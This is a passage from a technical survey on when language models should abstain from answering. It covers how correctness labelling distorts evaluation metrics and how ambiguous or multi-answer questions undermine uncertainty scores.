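In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, stating the target t in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 − t, an error lost t and an abstention earned 0, which are the scores of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by 1 − t. They trained each of four versions three times with reinforcement learning, using targets of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested them at 65% and 85%.

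The two alternatives left the answering model unchanged. One abstained when the model's calibrated probability that its own answer was true fell below a threshold. The other used a learned selector, a separately fine-tuned copy of the model that judged 8,000 sample answers during training. The table shows averages across the two targets, except for the error rates, which are calculated from all the answers pooled together.

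| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Error rate | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, target in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated threshold | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 0.043 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

Reinforcement learning worked far better than prompting alone, but the differences between its four versions varied so much from run to run that the researchers drew no conclusion about which choices helped. The best version answered more TriviaQA questions than the calibrated threshold did, with a slightly lower error rate, but still scored lower, probably because its coverage barely changed with the target. Raising the target from 65% to 85% lowered its coverage by only two percentage points, while the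 selector's fell from about 41% to 21%.

The comparison is uneven because the selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning versions on 504. No method beat constant abstention on NQ-Open, a dataset that wasn't used to train the models or set the thresholds. Grading errors may explain part of that failure. A review of 150 replies from the two datasets found 40 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong. Correcting the grades of the reviewed replies raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish from constant abstention.

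### What defenders of training can reply

Both comparisons used short factual questions that have an answer. Li and Gu also got large gains from very little training on questions that can't be answered as they stand. They trained a model on one arithmetic problem about the price of a phone call, with the starting rate missing. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model, given a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The model being trained wasn't given the instruction. In each of ten training steps, it wrote 32 replies and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on them. Nobody supplied an answer or marked the problem as unanswerable.

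The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 test questions in mathematics, history and science.

| Version | Answerable questions: right | Unanswerable questions: abstained | Average tokens on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 4,524 |
| Original with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 1,647 |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 1,427 |
| Trained on the one problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 2,117 |

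Restoring the missing rate to the training problem removed the gain, so the gain depended on leaving it out. The 8B version improved by a similar amount, but the 1.7B version did slightly worse than the original model with the instruction.

This answers only part of the objection. The trained model also abstained on 3.2% of the answerable questions, up from none, so it too moved to a different operating point. And when a question omits a starting rate, no reader can answer it, so "This can't be answered" is the correct answer, which Kamath and colleagues distinguish from rejection. Recognizing that a question lacks information doesn't show that a model can detect when it can't recall a fact, such as a date.

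Defenders can also point out that a gate based on semantic entropy needs several replies to each question, and one based on a probe needs access to activations and a set of labelled answers. Both usually act after the model has written its answer, whereas a model trained to abstain can stop early, as the token counts above show. Its reply can also identify the missing fact, unlike a bare rejection.

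The weak response to stated targets may be a limitation of small models. The models in the two October comparisons have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues list larger models as an open question. The four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough to avoid losing points at the higher penalties.

A gate can also use the internal signals that motivate this proposal. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the activations of the components most involved in the decision, typically about 5% of those in the model. Its decisions to answer or abstain were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference, with fewer than half as many needless abstentions. Training can also be combined with thresholds. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* builds the trade-off between coverage and risk into fine-tuning, and reports better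 abstention than standard baselines on general and medical questions. Che and colleagues similarly train the model to report its confidence and let whoever deploys it choose the threshold.

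## Can free-form answers be labelled right or wrong?

All five proposals depend on knowing which answers were right. Researchers use that information to train rejectors, set thresholds, assign rewards and compute every point on a risk-coverage curve. They can check a classifier's output by comparing the predicted label with the true one. For generated text, they use a correctness function, a procedure that labels an answer right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer from a dataset. This procedure can fail badly, as exact matching did in Terven and colleagues' test.

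People could label the answers instead, but they rarely do. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Software labelled the answers in 61 of them, and only 14 of those 61 checked the software against human judgement.

### Five ways to mark an answer

Suppose a model is asked when the Berlin Wall fell, and the reference answer is "9 November 1989". It is sampled three times and answers "The Berlin Wall fell on the night of 9 November 1989", "8 November 1989" and "November 1989". The first answer is right, the second is a day early, and the third is true but leaves out the day.

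Exact match accepts only the reference's own wording, so it marks all three wrong.

Word-overlap measures give partial credit for shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Its F1 version doubles the length of that series and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. The full sentence has 11 words and shares three with the reference, so it scores 6/14, or 0.43. The wrong date scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the vague one 4/5, or 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, which several papers have used, the function rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. No threshold fixes this, because the wrong answer scores higher. The recall version divides by the length of the reference alone, so extra words don't lower the score. It gives the right answer 1.00 and the other two 0.67, but it would also give 1.00 to a reply that listed ten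 dates, including the right one.

Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn the answer and the reference into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the lists align. It can give a high score to a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference. It is less suited to dates, since the wrong answer "8 November 1989" differs from the reference by one digit and would probably also score very high.

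Entailment, the standard used for the FDR-E in proposal one, requires the answer to imply the reference. It handles the first two answers correctly and rejects the third, because the month doesn't imply the day.

A judging model is a language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and outputs yes or no. Its verdict on "November 1989" may depend on the prompt. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) used two prompts in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. With one, the model judges whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. With the other, it is given the expected answer as an example and judges whether the proposed answer is correct. A careful judge could output no for the first and yes for the second.

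| Correctness function | "The Berlin Wall fell on the night of 9 November 1989" | "8 November 1989" | "November 1989" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | wrong (0.43) | right (0.67) | right (0.80) |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | right (1.00) | wrong (0.67) | wrong (0.67) |
| Embedding similarity | depends on the threshold | probably right | probably right |
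| Entailment | right | wrong | wrong |
| Judging model | right | wrong | depends on the prompt |

Some disagreements come from the software. ROUGE-2 counts matching two-word sequences, and BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the usual implementations return zero if either text has fewer than two words (for ROUGE-2) or four words (for BLEU). Most reference answers in the question-answering datasets they examined have only one or two words, so a perfect answer can score zero.

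### Agreement with people

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) evaluated eight uncertainty methods under seven correctness functions and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the function. The evaluation used single-sentence answers from four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to questions from four datasets.

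Four people judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to test which labelling functions could be trusted. Two functions agreed best with the human labels. One used Qwen2.5-72B as a judge, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next. The other word-overlap and embedding measures depended heavily on their thresholds. Some thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label, and the best threshold varied with the dataset and the length of the answers.

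The annotators had instructions to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference, so a mistake in the reference can make the label wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious labelling problems in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judging models disagreed most. For a question about what kodkods and margays are, the stored answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". Another question is who became prime minister of Canada in November "last year", with no year given.

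Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judged answers by whether they were factually correct rather than whether they matched a reference. Their annotators saw the question and the answer but not the reference, and looked up the facts themselves. The answers came from EVOUNA, a collection of replies from five question-answering systems, already labelled by comparison with reference answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the replies marked incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct are factually wrong.

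The table compares several graders with these factual labels. Graders can give scores between 0 and 1, so the first column shows how far the scores of right answers fell below 1 on average, and the second shows the average score of wrong answers. Lower is better in both columns.

| Grader | Credit withheld from right answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
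| Word overlap (F1) | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Reference appears somewhere in the answer | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Judging model with references | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| FactForm, a judging model with references and looked-up facts | 0.08 | 0.07 |

FactForm is Feng and colleagues' own grader. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a false statement about what was asked. It checks other answers against a note based on Wikipedia, which it prepares from the question alone so that the answer can't influence the search. Its advantage came from answers that the references had missed. On the answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the judge given only the references was more accurate, so looking things up doesn't always help.

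### Random errors and shared errors

An imperfect correctness function can still give a fair comparison of confidence scores if its errors are random. Most comparisons use AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a better score than a random wrong one. Suppose the function flips each label with probability p, regardless of the answer, and that right and wrong answers are about equally common. Take a pair in which one answer has the label "right" and the other "wrong". There are three possibilities:

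- With probability (1 − p)², both labels are correct, and the score orders the pair correctly with probability AUROC.
- With probability p², both labels are false, and the chance is 1 − AUROC.
- With probability 2p(1 − p), one label is false, so both answers are really right or both are really wrong. The chance is then one half.

Adding these up gives the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive:

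measured AUROC = AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p.

With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but their order does not change.

Random labelling errors do more damage when wrong answers are rare, as they are when strong models answer easy questions. If 90 of 100 answers are right and the function flips a tenth of the labels, it marks nine right answers and nine wrong ones as wrong. Half of the apparent errors are then correct answers. A more general formula by Santilli and colleagues gives a measured AUROC of about 0.65 in this case, when the true value is 0.80.

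Labelling errors are more harmful when they share a cause with the confidence score, because they can change the ranking. Suppose there are 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with 30 right answers in each group. Length is unrelated to correctness, so a score that ranks short answers above long ones has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the correctness function marks half of the long right answers as wrong, as ROUGE-L F1 did with the sentence about the Berlin Wall. The labels now count 30 short answers as right but only 15 long ones, and the score's AUROC rises to 0.65. Sequence probability also falls with length, so the same mistake inflates its AUROC.

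Santilli and colleagues found this effect in their data. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty methods when word overlap or embeddings supplied the labels, but came last when a judging model or AlignScore supplied them. The researchers suggest that this bias may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in an earlier benchmark.

Factors other than length can also affect both confidence scores and correctness labels, though length is the easiest to find. Rare words can make a model less certain and reduce its answer's overlap with the reference. If the same model judges the answers and supplies the confidence scores, a misconception can affect both.

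### Convenient functions and averaged judges

Researchers who can choose among many correctness functions can pick one that favours their method. To measure this effect, Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty scores on question-answering data and recorded how often each ranked in the top three. With labels from a range of judging models, perplexity ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases. When they chose the correctness function to suit perplexity, its share rose to 44.4%. The share for answer length, another of the scores, rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

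Answer length did fairly well even when models judged the answers, but it came last in Santilli and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different models and datasets, and in some settings a long answer may really indicate an error.

As a remedy, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose averaging over judges. They label the answers with several combinations of judging model and prompt, calculate the AUROC under each set of labels, and report the mean. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and adding more after about ten reduced it little further. The judging for all their experiments cost about $40.

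Averaging judges' scores reduces only the errors that the judges don't share. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, reports that the judging models shared about two-thirds of their errors. For factual questions, Feng and colleagues found that incomplete reference answers are a likely source of shared errors. They examined 26 answers that the EVOUNA labels counted as wrong but their own annotators found correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Adding more judges with the same incomplete references would not have closed that gap.

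### How good are the judges now?

In recent results, agreement between model judges and people ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance. Most of these results use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Agreement is highest for short answers with a reference, where *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.97 between the judging model and one annotator and 0.93 with the other. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.95 with each other. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a small model's answers to students' questions about policies, and the judge's kappa with people was only 0.14 for correctness. The judge also gave higher scores, averaging 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.24 for people.

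Judges that agree with people about equally often can also differ in which answers they tend to get wrong. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on questions about legislation, where it agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected 15% of the right answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones, partly because it was strict with answers that were true but not specific enough. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, the judge checked short true-or-false criteria and agreed with people 89.9% of the time. It passed 16% of the criteria that people had failed and failed 8% of those that people had passed.

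Ilia and Aziz show why a judge's overall agreement with human labels is a poor guide to whether it will rank uncertainty methods correctly. They had people label answers by four small models to 300 factual questions, a third of them ambiguous, and then ranked seven uncertainty methods using the human labels and using automatic labels from correctness functions. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, asking the model how confident it was worked best under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. The good correctness functions lowered this score by 0.11 on average, and the medium ones by 0.22. The worst method scored 0.69 under human labels and lost only 0.07 with the good functions and 0.05 with the medium ones. Under the medium functions, asking the model for its confidence had an average rank of 4.3 out of seven.

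Random errors would explain some of this, because they lower a high AUROC more than a low one, but they wouldn't change the order of the methods. Even functions that matched human labels about equally well sometimes produced quite different rankings. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking a function on the comparison it will be used for, by ranking the methods with human labels on a sample of the answers. In their experiments, a fairly small sample was enough to tell good functions from bad ones.

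Human annotators also disagree about which answers are correct. In Ilia and Aziz's study, agreement between two annotators had a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on ambiguous questions. Feng and colleagues' annotators, who looked up facts for themselves, had a kappa of 0.74. In *CulturalRiddles*, kappa ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian riddles to 1.00 for Luganda ones, and people disagreed more often on answers that the judges also disagreed on. When informed people can't agree on labels, a system's error rate is uncertain by at least the amount of their disagreement, regardless of the software used to calculate it.

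### Running the program instead

This problem is much smaller for computer programs, because running tests can replace comparing texts. The method of Jeong and colleagues, described under proposal one, used at least 600 automatically generated tests for each problem.

Running programs also gives a better way to group samples by meaning. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled 12 programs for each programming-contest problem and grouped programs that gave identical outputs on generated test inputs. They calculated semantic entropy over the groups, as in proposal two. The table shows how many of the right programs a system could return while returning at most 5% of the wrong ones. In the last column, half of the samples come from a second model.

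| Model | Groups from entailment | Groups from outputs | Groups from outputs, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.6% | 18.0% | 48.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5.8% | 40.5% | 60.4% |

Entailment between programs was practically useless here, because a system that accepted programs at random would return 5% of the correct ones. Grouping programs by their embeddings also gave a much weaker signal than grouping them by their outputs.

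A second model helps when one model repeats the same error. Wei and colleagues looked at easier problems on which a model got at least three of six programs wrong. At least five of the six programs shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. The share fell to 6% when three of the six programs came from each model.

Tests can still give the wrong label. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically on every input, so a finite set of tests may miss the input on which they differ. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured success rates fell when researchers added more tests. If the reference program behind their own tests had a bug, the tests would treat its wrong output as correct. A language model can write tests without a reference program, but Wei and colleagues warn that the model may misunderstand the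 problem and expect the wrong output. Grouping programs by their outputs avoids that risk because it needs only inputs, but it shows only that the programs agree.

Wei and colleagues also require problems to have a well-defined target, which excludes tasks with several acceptable behaviours. "Write a function that sorts these numbers" has one correct output for each input, while "design a pleasant home page" does not. Some writing tasks can still be checked exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used COLLIE, a dataset that asks for text meeting stated constraints, and a program can verify whether the text meets them. Models used as judges did poorly on COLLIE unless the prompt was adapted to the task, because a good answer may have a completely different meaning from the reference.

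### What label errors do to a risk-coverage curve

Label errors change the height of the risk-coverage curve first. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) labelled the same answers to 790 questions in two ways. Word overlap marked 25.9% as correct and left 36.5% as ambiguous, while a judging model marked 54.6% as correct. The AUROC of the uncertainty score hardly changed, at 0.57 and 0.60, but the two methods give very different error rates at full coverage. In the legal test, the judge's labels imply an error rate of 38%, compared with 28% by human labels.

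The shape of the curve depends on which predictions are marked as errors. In the first section's example of five predictions, the area under the curve was 0.197. If a correctness function wrongly marks the most confident prediction as an error, the area rises to 0.65, but if it wrongly marks the least confident prediction as right, the area falls only to 0.16. The left end of a curve is based on only the few answers in which the system is most confident, so a handful of wrong labels there can make a reliable system look unreliable.

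Bad labels can also change which answers a system gives. Feng and colleagues had two models answer questions and state their confidence. They then used exact-match labels to choose between the stated confidence and several adjusted versions, favouring the smallest mean squared gap between confidence and label. On 141 test answers, exact match marked 48 of the 115 correct answers as wrong and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The adjusted scores, which were fitted to such labels, were therefore too low. Their mean squared gap was 0.239 smaller than that of the stated confidence under exact match, but 0.103 larger under human labels.

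At a threshold of 0.8, which Chow's rule sets when c = 0.2, the adjusted scores withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than the confidence the models originally stated, and 7.8 more wrong ones. The extra abstentions on correct answers add 57.4 × 0.2, or about 11.5, to the total penalty, and the avoided errors remove 7.8 × 0.8, or about 6.2, so the system would have done better with the original confidence. When Feng and colleagues repeated the study on 255 new questions, the loss was much smaller, at 0.017, and they couldn't rule out that it was zero. The size of the effect evidently depends on the questions and the models.

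Curves from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used the same correctness function. Kuhn and colleagues labelled answers by word overlap when they introduced semantic entropy, while Farquhar and colleagues also used a judging model. A difference between their AUROC figures may come as much from the labels as from the method. Comparisons within one paper are safer, but a shared bias can still favour one of the scores. Results deserve the most confidence when they use human labels, as in Mohri and colleagues' tests of a trained rejector, or when they show large gaps that persist under several correctness functions.

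## What if several answers are right?

Suppose a user writes, "Name a mountain higher than 8,000 metres." There are fourteen, and a model that knows them all might name each one equally often. Every answer is right, but each has a probability of only 1/14, or about 0.07. Chow's rule treats the other 0.93 as the chance of an error, so it rejects the answer unless the threshold c is at least 0.93.

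When "Everest" and "K2" are both right answers to a question, they don't exclude each other as the labels 4 and 9 do in digit classification. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, doesn't help, because the two answers have different meanings. Expected utility also fails if K2 gets no credit when the ideal answer is Everest.

Lowering the threshold would let errors through. Suppose the user asks instead which of the fourteen peaks was the last to be climbed. The answer is Shishapangma, in 1964. A model that hasn't learned this might pick one of the fourteen at random. Its answers would then have the same distribution as before, but 93% of them would be wrong.

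### Many answers, two readings or a dispute

A question can have several plausible answers for different reasons, and the best response depends on the reason. The question about mountains has many acceptable answers, so the model should give any one of them.

Other questions are ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) takes an example from AmbigQA, a dataset of search questions, many of them ambiguous. If someone asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, the answer is "dyslexia" if they mean the learning disability and "anagram" if they mean the word game. Each reading has one right answer, and the other answer is useless to that user, so the model should find out which reading they meant.

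Informed people disagree on some questions. One example is "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", from NCQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. The collapse of Roman institutions supports a yes, and the achievements of the Islamic world and the Carolingian empire support a no. A good reply would explain the disagreement.

### Opposite effects on the scores

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares the first two cases with ordinary questions. Its dataset contains 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out a fact needed to answer it, for instance by asking about "those tournaments" without naming them.

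The table shows how well four scores identified wrong answers, averaged over five models. The scale runs from 0 for random rejection to 1 for a perfect ordering. Any answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong unless the model asks for clarification. For stated confidence, the model sees its own answer and gives the probability that it is correct.

| Score | Single-answer questions | Several right answers | Single-answer and ambiguous | All three kinds |
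|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores in the study did worse on average in the last three columns than in the first, for two opposite reasons. When a question has several right answers, the model spreads its probability over them, so right answers look uncertain. When a question is ambiguous, the model tends to settle on one reading and repeat it, so its answers look more certain than ordinary wrong answers. A system that abstains when uncertainty is high would therefore withhold some good answers to the first kind of question and return guesses to the second.

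The first problem may be worse for models that know more. With Llama 3.3 70B, every score fell by at least 0.39 on questions with several right answers. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, some scores improved slightly, possibly because these smaller models know only one of the right answers and keep giving it. The problem also affects newer models. One measure of similarity among samples fell from 0.690 to 0.269 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.623 to 0.180 for GPT-5.6.

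Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) had already observed the spreading directly in *MAQA*. They built a set of 2,042 unambiguous questions that each have several answers, and asked models to list every answer. On factual questions with more correct answers, the largest token probability at the start of each correct answer was lower. The sum of the five largest probabilities stayed about the same, so the probability had moved to other leading candidates rather than scattering over the whole vocabulary.

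### Dividing uncertainty into two kinds

A natural remedy is to measure the uncertainty that comes from the question separately from the uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance. Researchers call the first aleatoric and the second epistemic. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both by comparing two distributions over semantic classes. The model's distribution is p, and p* is the true distribution of answers. Then

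−Σ p*(y) ln p(y) = −Σ p*(y) ln p*(y) + Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)].

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the entropy of the true answers, which more knowledge cannot reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the two become more different.

For the two questions about mountains, the total is the same, but the parts are reversed:

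| Question | Entropy of the model's answers | Part due to the question | Part due to ignorance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a mountain higher than 8,000 metres | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0 | 0% |
| Which of them had the latest first ascent? | 2.64 | 0 | 2.64 | 93% |

Samples from the model give an estimate of p but no separate information about p*. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of p alone can recover the division. For any p, the true distribution might be p itself, in which case the model's ignorance is zero. It is also possible that the only right answer is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the ignorance is at least ln K. Samples from the model cannot distinguish these cases, however many are drawn.

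When each question has only one right answer, a model that spreads its probability widely must give that answer little probability, which is why the usual scores work on ordinary trivia questions.

Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. If fourteen models each name a different mountain with complete confidence, disagreement between them is at its maximum even though every answer is correct.

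### Iterated prompting

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 that collects more than one set of independent samples. The model answers the question, then answers it again with its earlier answer in the prompt. The idea is that the earlier answer will sway a model that hasn't learned the possible answers, but not one that has.

The score is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how far they depend on each other:

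Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the probability of answering a first and b second. Suppose a model answers "Elsa" or "Anna" equally often when someone asks for a princess in the film *Frozen*. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25, and the score is zero. If the model always repeats its first answer, the score is ln 2, or 0.69.

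The test assumes that a model that knows both princesses will not simply repeat the name it has just seen in its prompt. If a model did repeat the name, the test would wrongly classify it as ignorant. Tomov and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, citing research on models whose knowledge conflicts with their prompts.

They compared the test with other scores on MAQA* and AmbigQA*, two datasets of questions with several answers. To estimate p*, they counted how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's keywords, and used an entailment model to check the matches. "Elsa" had 188 matches and "Anna" had 91, so p* is 0.67 for "Elsa" and 0.33 for "Anna". The table shows how often each score correctly ordered two questions by how ignorant the base version of Gemma 3 12B was about them. Chance is 0.5. The last row uses three different models.

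| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Sequence probability | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Iterated prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Iterated prompting did about as well as semantic entropy, so it provided little of the intended separation. But Staliūnaitė and colleagues found it much worse than semantic entropy at predicting errors, even on TriviaQA.

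These results are less damaging to the reject option than they look, because ignorance in this sense isn't the chance of an error. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time is never wrong, but its ignorance is 0.89 because its distribution is far from Wikipedia's. A model that gives the only right answer to a question 41% of the time has the same ignorance.

Both studies tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on questions that come largely from the same source. On MAQA*, semantic entropy scored 0.53 at ranking questions by the model's ignorance, which is close to chance. In *Why Don't You Know?*, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 on questions with several right answers, compared with 0.80 on questions with one. The second measurement is the relevant one for deciding whether to answer, and it shows a moderate loss.

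### Learning which questions are ambiguous

Labelled examples can supply some of the information that samples lack. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous, and used its output to adjust their predictions of error. For example, when asked how many levels Pac-Man has, both 256 and 21 count as right. The estimated chance of an error was 74% using semantic entropy alone and 0% after the adjustment.

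For Qwen3-14B, one form of the adjustment raised semantic entropy's score from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA, on the same scale as the table from *Why Don't You Know?*. But the scores reached only 0.47 and 0.67 when the adjustment used the datasets' own ambiguity labels instead of the classifier's predictions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability of ambiguity is more informative than a yes-or-no label. That probability may also reflect how hard a question is, in which case part of the gain has little to do with ambiguity.

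The NCQA results show how the grading of disputed questions can distort an evaluation. Disputed questions made up 82 of the 100 test questions, and both "yes" and "no" counted as right on them, so all eight of Qwen3-14B's errors were on the other 18. With labels that showed which questions were disputed, the score rose to about 0.97, because a system could avoid nearly all errors by answering the disputed questions and abstaining on the rest. Such a system would be most willing to give an unqualified "yes" on questions where the evidence conflicts.

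### Judging the answer and ignoring the spread

The acceptability rule from proposal one is unaffected by the spread across the right answers, because η(x), the probability that the answer is acceptable, is 1 for any of the fourteen mountains. The rule restores the first two of the five assumptions, a fixed set of labels and one right label per input. We still need a source for the third, a sound probability for each label.

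On questions with several right answers, the performance of the model's stated confidence dropped more on average than that of any of the other 15 scores, even though the spread across answers should not affect it, since the model judges only one. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 0.855 to 0.295, but these figures are uncertain because the model made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and 44 on the others. For GPT-5.4 it fell less, from 0.625 to 0.475. The prompt asked for the probability that "your guess is correct", which may have suggested that only one answer could be correct.

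Human labels are a better source if the labelers accept every good answer, not just the one in a dataset. Mohri and colleagues define a set of acceptable outputs for each input, based on a similarity measure that they concede may be hard to specify and may require expert annotators.

Ambiguous questions are harder to label because an annotator can't tell whether "dyslexia" is acceptable without knowing what the user meant. If the annotator accepts either reading, η(x) will move towards 1, and the system will confidently give some users the answer to a question they didn't ask.

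### Asking which reading the user meant

When a question is ambiguous, asking the user to clarify it can restore the second assumption, since the clarified question usually has one right answer. Asking also gives the system a third option besides answering and abstaining, with its own penalty.

Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and the model has a 95% chance of being right once it knows which one the user meant. With c = 0.2 and a cost k for asking, the expected costs are:

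- answering one reading now: 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525
- abstaining: 0.2
- asking, then answering: k + 0.05

Asking is best if k is below 0.15. In general, the system should ask if k plus the expected loss of its best action after the user's reply is lower than the expected loss of answering or abstaining now. For the question about naming a mountain, answering already has zero expected loss, so asking would only waste the user's time. Asking also doesn't help if the model doesn't know the answer under any reading.

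*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes testing whether clarification would help by having a system write several clarified versions of a question and compare its answers to them. If the model always answers "dyslexia" to one version and "anagram" to another, the uncertainty came from the question. If its answers to each version still vary, clarification hasn't removed the uncertainty. But Yang and colleagues point out that even a clear question, such as one about sources of renewable energy, can have several answers. Under this test, that variety would look like a lack of knowledge.

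Detecting ambiguity is the harder part. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues report in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* that earlier attempts to detect it by prompting a model did little better than random guessing. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained classifiers that reached an AUROC of about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. A system relying on such classifiers would often ask for clarification it didn't need and often miss ambiguous questions.

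Models also seldom ask for clarification unless told to. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Llama 3.1 8B did so on 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, Qwen2.5 14B on 0.7%, and the other three models never did. But the prompt instructed them to provide only a short answer, which probably discouraged such requests.

### Returning several answers

A system can also return all the answers it rates as right. If the user asks for every mountain above 8,000 metres, the complete list is the one right answer, which restores the second assumption. Agreement among samples becomes informative again, because a model that has learned the list will give the same names each time.

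Yang and colleagues found that when models had to list all the answers to factual questions, agreement among five samples predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for questions with one answer. One model, Qwen1.5-7B, had a much larger drop, from 0.82 to 0.62.

But lists make the first assumption harder to satisfy. A hundred candidate mountains give about 10^30 possible lists, and a list can be partly right. Yang and colleagues scored each list by the share of its entries that were correct, so thirteen right names and one wrong one get 93%. A list that contains only "Everest" gets 100%, although it omits the other thirteen mountains. A loss of 0 or 1 would count both lists as wrong.

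For an ambiguous question, the system can give an answer for each reading: "dyslexia" for the learning disability and "anagram" for the word game. This saves the user a round of questions but works only when there are few readings. If someone asks when "that building" went up, a list of every building and its date is no use. On a disputed question, the reply can set out both positions, and a reference answer that gives only one of them would then be a poor basis for marking it. (Some methods return sets of answers with a statistical guarantee, which raises separate problems.)

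### When it depends on the reader

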